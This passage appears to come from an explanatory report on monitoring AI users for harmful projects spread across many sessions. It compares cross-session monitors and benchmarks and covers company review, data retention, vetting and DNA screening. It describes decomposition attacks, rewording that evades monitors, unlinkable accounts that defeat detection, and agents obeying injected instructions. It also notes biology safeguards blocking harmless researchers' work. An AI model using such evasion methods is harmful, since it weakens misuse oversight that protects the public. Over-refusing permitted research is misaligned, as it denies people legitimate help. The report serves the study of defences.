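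However, the early monitors tracked history only within a single conversation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, point out that Chen and colleagues' monitor relies on a continuous session from an identifiable user, and that their collection contains no unrelated requests. A monitor for a forty-session project has to carry information from each session to the next and handle the person's unrelated requests.

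| Design | What it reads | What it keeps | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session monitor | One session | Nothing | That session |
| Sequential monitor | The conversation so far | The current conversation | The requests together, or the latest action |
| Full log | Every session | Everything | The whole history at once |
| Compressed history | Every session | The most suspicious messages | Those messages together |
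| Account inventory | The model's replies in every session | A list of what the user has obtained | How complete the list is |

Keeping everything can hide the evidence. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared three of these designs, using the same Claude model as the judge each time. The test had 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, most of them spread over 20 to 40 sessions. In a second version, another model had reworded sessions that looked suspicious on their own.

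| Monitor | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session monitor | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Compressed history | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

The session monitor caught every original attack but also raised false alarms on 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. Reading the full log reduced the false alarms but didn't improve recall. The log never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the missed attacks. Azarafrooz attributes them to dilution, in which a large amount of ordinary work makes the whole history look ordinary. In six of the reworded attacks, the model flagged at least one session when it read the sessions one at a time, but missed the attack when it read them together.

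Because there are so few scenarios, Azarafrooz treats the numbers as a rough guide, not a ranking. The advantage of compression is also hard to isolate, because the model received different instructions when it read a compressed history. Sorting and merging entries may have helped more than discarding them, since the attack scenarios average about 26 messages and the compressed history has room for 50 entries. All the false alarms from the full log and the compressed history came from the 14 harmless scenarios designed to resemble attacks, and the full-log monitor flagged half of those. A test that used only obviously innocent accounts would have produced no false alarms from either monitor.

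### A checklist for each account

Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, stores checklists instead of messages. Experts first list the things a person would need to obtain to carry out a known threat. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies, but not the user's requests, and ticks every item the replies supplied. The ticks stay on the account's record, and Magnet flags the account when any list is complete enough.

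A harmless list for the greenhouse might have five items: a frame design, a pump specification, a wiring plan, a control program and a method for calibrating the sensor. With 1 for an item obtained and 0 for an item not obtained, in that order, two sessions might add up like this:

| | Frame | Pump | Wiring | Program | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April session | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| May session | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
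| Account | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The account gets a 1 for each item marked 1 in either session. It now has three of the five items, so a threshold of 60% would flag the account. The control program appears in both sessions but counts once, and a session about a birthday party would add nothing. The beginner's explanation of why she wants a pump also has no effect. Isak and Dressman consider this an advantage, because it is easy to write a false explanation but harder to disguise what the model produced.

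One evaluation compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios. All three used the same language model and lists of threats. The compressed history kept the 20 messages that most resembled something on the lists.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Account inventory | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

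F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one score, 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is low if either is low. The inventory's precision in the table follows from its recall and F1.

The percentages fit a test with 168 harmful scenarios and 168 harmless ones. If that was the split, the session monitor caught 75 harmful scenarios with three false alarms, the compressed history caught 121 with seven, and the inventory caught 126 with six. Combining sessions clearly helped, since the two methods that did so each caught at least 46 more harmful scenarios than the session monitor. The inventory caught five more than the compressed history, a difference that could easily be chance. Precision would be much lower among real users, because very few of them are building anything harmful.

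The test may favour the inventory, because a scenario counted as harmful if the user had obtained at least half of the components on a list, which is close to what the inventory itself measures. Some of the scenarios counted as harmless were failed attempts at the same attacks. A monitor was penalised for flagging these, although a company would probably want the warning.

Its scope is also narrow. The scenarios cover two kinds of harm, one digital and one involving a simple physical weapon, and each attack took only a few sessions. Isak and Dressman assume that each user has one account and that the model has no memory feature. They note that a memory feature could help a monitor by gathering a project's history in one place, but would also let an attacker carry information from one session to the next.

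The monitor detects only threats that experts have already broken down into components. This suits Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons. It suits CB-2 much less, because nobody can list all the components of a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

A checklist whose ticks never expire helps detect slow projects, but innocent accounts also accumulate ticks. Suppose each ordinary session has a 1% chance of supplying any given item on a five-item list. After 10 sessions, fewer than 1% of innocent accounts would have three or more items ticked. After 40 sessions about 21% would, and after 400 nearly all would. Ticks could expire after a few months, but then the record might lose the early stages of the projects it is meant to catch. How long a company may keep such records is also a privacy question.

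The list records what someone has obtained, so it might miss some of the most valuable help a model gives. The diagnosis in late May rescued the greenhouse project but supplied no new component, because the beginner already had a pump, a sensor and a control program. Experts could add troubleshooting as an item, but almost every hobbyist would soon have it ticked off.

### Timing and the harm window

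A correct warning is of little use if it comes after the harm, so Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts to measure when monitors raise warnings, and tested 17 monitor configurations on it. Some transcripts show decomposition, in which a user spreads a harmful goal over a conversation with an agent. Others show prompt injection, in which an agent obeys harmful instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email. The results below are for decomposition, which is closer to long-horizon project scaffolding.

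Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it carries out the step that achieves the overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside this window. If the window runs from message 25 to message 68, a first flag at message 10 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in the window |
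|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation; the requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.95 means the monitor ranks 95 of every 100 such pairs correctly. The calculation uses the highest score each transcript receives, so the timing of a flag doesn't affect AUC. A monitor that flagged every harmful transcript at the first message, and no harmless ones, would have a perfect AUC of 1 but get no credit for timing. The monitors in the table had a milder version of this problem, because almost all of their badly timed flags were early.

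How much an early flag matters depends on what the flag does. A flag that automatically ends the conversation may stop someone over a preparatory step that harmless users also take, but if the flag only starts an investigation, earlier is usually better. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that in 20 of them the transcript already contained something harmful. The timing scores therefore understate how useful these monitors could be against a project that takes months, which gives investigators time to look more closely.

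Many of the early flags also came only a few messages before the window. The typical window for decomposition was ten messages long, and accepting flags up to four messages early raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. The start of the window is uncertain because AI raters chose it, and when a different model repeated the work on 40 transcripts, its choice matched theirs exactly about two thirds of the time.

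Monitors also had trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues edited copies of harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses as soon as harm appears. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. They count those flags as errors because no harm followed. For someone reviewing a whole account, though, a refused request is good evidence of what the user wants. An inventory of what the user has obtained would leave that request out, which is one reason Isak and Dressman recommend tracking intent and capability separately.

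The benchmark is synthetic, with one model, Gemma 4, writing the agents' messages and simulating the results of their actions. Every transcript is a single digital run in which the agent carries out the harmful step and the log records it. When a person does the building, that step happens offline, in a place like a garden or a workshop. The person may tell the model days later or not at all, so a monitor can't locate the end of the window from the log. Ten messages could also take anywhere from a minute to three weeks, depending on the project.

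### Finding the links between sessions

A monitor that combines sessions has to identify which ones belong together. Account numbers are enough only if each person uses a single account, so researchers have tried other ways to link sessions.

One approach links sessions through the traces they share. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) recreates 24 reported cyber campaigns as sets of separate sessions. Its monitors connect actions that share a session, a file or an internet address, then assess the resulting network. Seven versions of the monitor reached overall F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96. On individual campaigns, the best version's scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, with the lowest on a campaign that had very few harmful actions to find.

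These scores probably overstate the monitors' ability, because the monitors trained on variations of the same campaigns they later had to recognise. A language model also wrote the harmless sessions, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors might be able to distinguish them from the harmful ones for reasons unrelated to harm. Sessions in a physical project may also share few traces. Two programming sessions often mention the same file, but the link between the greenhouse sessions is a half-built frame that appears in no log.

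Another approach groups requests by their content. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that does this across accounts as requests arrive. It gives each request a suspicion score, groups it with similar earlier requests, and has a language model read a group only when enough suspicion has built up. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

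Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, a monitor that grouped conversations caught between 81% and 87% of the attacks, at a false positive rate of 2.4% to 3.1%. A standard monitor, which read each conversation separately, caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, the grouping monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor caught 55%, at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. Grouping also caught attacks about 30% earlier, but its advantage may shrink in real traffic, where the proportion of harmless conversations is much higher.

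Grouping by similarity works best when the parts of a project resemble one another, as the parts of a cyberattack often do. It works less well for a project split into questions about timber, pumps and programming. TwinGate trains a model to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together even when their subjects differ, and it uses no account information. It caught more than 76% of goals absent from its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. Those goals were mostly requests for harmful information, which a few answers can satisfy, rather than projects that someone has to build.

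*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a service can't link a persistent attacker's accounts, a monitor that uses only the service's request records can't both stop the attacker reliably and keep false alarms low.

### A test closer to a physical project

No published benchmark follows people building something over months, but researchers could run one with harmless projects. They might recruit 200 hobbyists to work with an AI model for four months and ask 20 of them to build a self-watering greenhouse. The other 180 would build garden ponds, indoor herb racks and irrigation systems from many of the same parts, and everyone would also use their accounts for unrelated tasks. The monitor would have to identify the greenhouse builders from their sessions alone.

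The 180 other projects matter as much as the 20 greenhouses. Azarafrooz's results show how much the false alarm rate depends on whether harmless cases resemble harmful ones. Someone building an irrigation system, for example, looks a lot like someone building a greenhouse. Researchers should also include professionals, who might order the same parts every week and would fill an inventory faster than a beginner.

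Participants would need to keep a diary of what they had built, because the monitor's log would not show it. Researchers could then use the diaries to check how far the project had progressed at the time of each flag. A flag in the first week of May, when the greenhouse had a frame and half its wiring, would leave time to act. A flag in late June would still count as a success in a test of recall, but it would come too late to be useful.

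The end of the window would also need a different definition. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the window closes when the agent achieves the harmful goal. But a person building something may stop needing the model well before the project is done, and after that a ban changes little. The Yemen group had reached that point with part of its work when Anthropic banned it, since its simulation toolkit already ran without Claude. The most useful measure would be the number of days from a flag to the last help the project depended on, minus the time investigators need to reach a decision.

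Researchers would also have to count false alarms per project, because small error rates accumulate over many sessions. Brown and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations in its more realistic setting. If mistakes were independent, a harmless project with forty sessions would have a

1 − 0.985^40 ≈ 45%

chance of at least one false flag. Mistakes are probably not independent, since a monitor that misreads one session about pumps may misread the next one too. That would concentrate the false alarms on fewer people, who would be flagged again and again for the same innocent project.

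## What limits the monitoring of real users?

Harmful projects are so rare that even an accurate monitor flags mostly innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 100 million accounts and that 100 of them belong to people working on something harmful. A monitor with 75% recall, the figure Magnet reached in its test, would flag 75 of the 100. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 100,000 harmless accounts. Its precision would be

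75 ÷ (75 + 100,000) ≈ 0.07%,

or about one correct flag in 1,300. Magnet's precision in the test was about 95%, but half of the test scenarios were apparently harmful.

Spending half an hour on each flagged account would take reviewers 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 28 people. A second stage of review therefore has to clear nearly all the harmless accounts without losing many of the 75 harmful ones. The table assumes that this stage keeps 80% of the harmful accounts.

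| Stage | Harmful accounts left | Harmless accounts left | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the monitor | 75 | About 100,000 | 0.07% |
| After a second stage with a 1% false positive rate | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| After a second stage with a 0.06% false positive rate | 60 | 60 | 50% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the second stage would need a lower false positive rate than the monitor had. Its cases would also be harder, because the 100,000 harmless accounts had already looked suspicious enough to be flagged.

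Nobody knows how many harmful accounts there are. If there were 10,000, the monitor's precision would rise to about 7%. The precision a company needs depends on what it does with flagged accounts. Being wrong 19 times out of 20 may be acceptable if a flag leads to a closer look at the account, but not if it leads to a police visit.

### From a flag to the police

AI companies review flags in steps. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read them in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or ban the user, who can appeal. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

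Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar process. The company's investigators also take leads from intelligence partners and public sources, and they try to work out who is behind the activity. A blocked request can also start an investigation, as it did in Anthropic's chikungunya case. In 2025, Google's terms for developers using its Gemini models also combined automated detection with staff review and allowed the company to suspend or close accounts.

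The companies publish some totals, but these don't show how accurate the process is. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. The share of all bans that were wrong is probably lower, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than people running fake accounts, but some innocent users will have given up without appealing.

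Police referrals are much rarer. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many cases OpenAI reviewed or how many referrals were justified. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two Anthropic referrals within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.

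Monitoring can also detect a dangerous user and still not prevent harm. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, its user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Victims, families and the provincial government have sued. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher standard for referring a user to the police.

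The South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*, points out that nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the killings. Jeong also writes that a company risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it hands over conversations. A company that looks for danger may have a heavier legal duty than one that never looks, which would give companies a reason to monitor less.

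The "imminent" criterion is a particular problem for long projects because a weapon that will take four months to build is not an imminent threat in the first month, even if the plan is credible. By the time the threat is imminent, the person may no longer need the model. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because users may not mention a target, a method or a date. In a February letter to a Canadian minister, it promised to keep examining how it judges imminent and credible risk. A separate standard for slow projects would help, perhaps one based on how serious the harm could be and how far the work has progressed.

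### Thirty days of a four-month project

Reviewers can only judge a user's history if the company has kept it. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began in June 2026 to require that prompts and outputs from its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had previously not kept. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs from its developer service for up to 30 days by default, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm.

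A 30-day log would cover about a quarter of the greenhouse project. By the time the beds flooded in the last week of May, it would no longer have included the plan from early March or the purchase of the cheap sensor. If the forty sessions were evenly spaced, the log would hold about ten at a time. In the earlier example of slightly suspicious sessions, ten sessions would multiply the odds of a harmful project by 14, compared with 36,000 for all forty.

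Records of consumer accounts can go back further. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that the company removes a conversation from its storage within 30 days after a user deletes it. If its systems flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. This longer retention helps with someone who has already asked for something alarming, but much less with a project whose sessions all look ordinary, because they don't get flagged.

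A company could delete conversations after 30 days and keep only a checklist of what each account had obtained, as Magnet does. The checklist would reveal less than the full conversations, but it would still be a long-term record on millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

Governments can also ask for whatever a company stores. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Those numbers are small for a company of OpenAI's size, but governments could obtain more data with each request if the company stored it for longer.

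### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies. Banks, hospitals and law firms value it because they handle other people's confidential information. It also prevents the provider from comparing one session with the next. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, which have since become more similar. Both companies have designed systems that examine stored sessions without requiring their staff to read them.

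OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, in which the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act. Customers see the full alert and may share more with OpenAI.

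Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system announced in September. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, and automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse. Flags go directly to the customer without requiring review by Anthropic staff. The customer's security team then has to deal with them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Until the system is available to them, eligible customers can use Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 models with no data retention.

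Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the suspect is an employee or someone using stolen credentials, because the customer knows its own staff and systems better than Anthropic does. It is much less useful when the customer itself is misusing the model. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI also receives a signal. But that signal contains only a category and a severity rating, which is weak evidence when most flags are wrong, and OpenAI's reviewers can't examine the context unless the customer shares it.

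After giving written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag.

### Projects that no single company sees

When someone uses several providers, each provider has only part of the history. In the example of slightly suspicious sessions, a provider that saw twenty of the forty sessions would multiply the odds by about 190 instead of 36,000. Two providers could recover the full figure by combining their records, but only if they shared the ordinary-looking sessions as well as the alarming ones.

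AI companies appear to share only limited information about misuse. Anthropic says it passes findings to other AI companies when an investigation shows that someone also used their models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern. These arrangements help once one company has caught someone. To detect a project that no company has noticed, companies would have to pool the histories of ordinary customers, which would intrude far more on privacy and expose business secrets to competitors.

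People can download open-weight models and run them themselves, so there may be no provider to keep a user's history or ban them. Anthropic adds that when another laboratory trains a model on Claude's answers, some of Claude's abilities carry over but Anthropic's safeguards don't.

Limits on monitoring make checks before release more important. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards, instead of relying on voluntary consultations. A review could delay or prevent the release of a dangerous open-weight model in the United States, but it would not directly bind developers elsewhere.

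### Vetting the user

Anthropic has concluded from cases such as the toxin and venom research that classifiers can't be the only safeguard in biology. It argues that where intent is unclear, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It wants to offer the strongest biological abilities only through trusted access, in which a company checks who users are and where they work before giving them fewer restrictions. It also wants to keep enough data to notice misuse afterwards.

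Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes such a programme for life scientists, developed with the US government. Approved participants can use Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. On the public version, Fable 5.1, life science research questions go to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead. OpenAI has its own scheme. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations about themselves and their intended uses.

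Vetting makes the problem of rare events more manageable. Among 20,000 approved accounts, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 20 false flags, few enough for investigators to examine each one. But a person's job is easier to check than their intentions. The army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would presumably have passed an institutional check. A dangerous user who has been approved also has access to the most capable models.

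Honest researchers bear much of the burden. Anthropic says its newer biology safeguards interrupt harmless elementary biology and medical questions 85% less often than the ones it launched with Fable 5. This helps students and patients a lot, but it doesn't help scientists with research questions. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a diabetes researcher complains of blocks on harmless requests. Another complaint is that researchers in small laboratories can't get enterprise accounts.

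A few complaints don't show how common the problem is. Outside tests can help. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* uses harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts to test whether safeguards distinguish between them. OpenAI has also partly addressed the complaint about access. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that qualified organisations without an enterprise account can use the company's specialised biology model in a workspace that OpenAI manages. People who do research on a personal account are still excluded.

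Supporters of open science object more broadly, because biology has long depended on freely shared tools and data. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, describes a RAND report that recommends protecting some of them. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, suggests tiers of access that would let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Owens notes that restrictions could slow research. The slowdown should be fairly small if the restricted tier covers only a few datasets, but it would grow if cautious officials kept adding more.

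Access also depends on where a scientist works. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only certain US organisations could use it, though the company said it was working with the government to include international partners. DIGIT reported that US export controls had restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier in the summer, until the government lifted them. A scientist in Nairobi could therefore get less help than a scientist in Boston with the same harmless project.

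Excluding honest foreign scientists also makes monitoring harder. In the earlier example, 90% of innocent projects concealed their location, nearly the same share as among weapons projects. If wider access reduced the share of innocent projects that did so to 10%, the proportion of concealed projects that belonged to weapons programmes would rise from about 1% to 9%. To widen access, however, Anthropic would need reliable checks on scientists in countries where the state may control the institutions that vouch for them.

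### Checks on DNA and other supplies

Suppliers can check an order without knowing whether the buyer used AI, so their checks also cover people who use open-weight models. The RAND report lists disrupting access to materials as one of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks.

The best-known example is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Under the US government's 2024 framework, federally funded scientists were to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, but the framework did not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025, an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to make compliance easier to enforce. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed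 binding rules in December 2025.

The evidence that screening works is mixed. In a test that Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have raised concern. Bettelheim and Owens report that scientists have also warned that AI can design sequences that screening software fails to recognise. A Microsoft-led team studied that weakness and worked with the software's makers to fix it. In results published in October 2025, the updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This shows that good software can detect most dangerous designs, but not how many suppliers use it or how carefully they follow up an alert.

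Since 2021, European Union law has required sellers of certain ingredients for explosives to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Such rules suit products with few ordinary uses, but a supplier of pumps or circuit boards has no reason to question most orders and sees only its own part of the project.

A supplier's warning could still be very useful to an AI company. In the example of 100 million accounts, a flag from the monitor has about a 0.07% chance of being correct. If a supplier had also reported the same person, and such reports were 500 times as common among people with harmful projects as among the innocent people the monitor flags, the chance would rise to about 27%. But to match reports with flags, AI companies and suppliers would have to share customers' identities, and most of the people they compared would be innocent.
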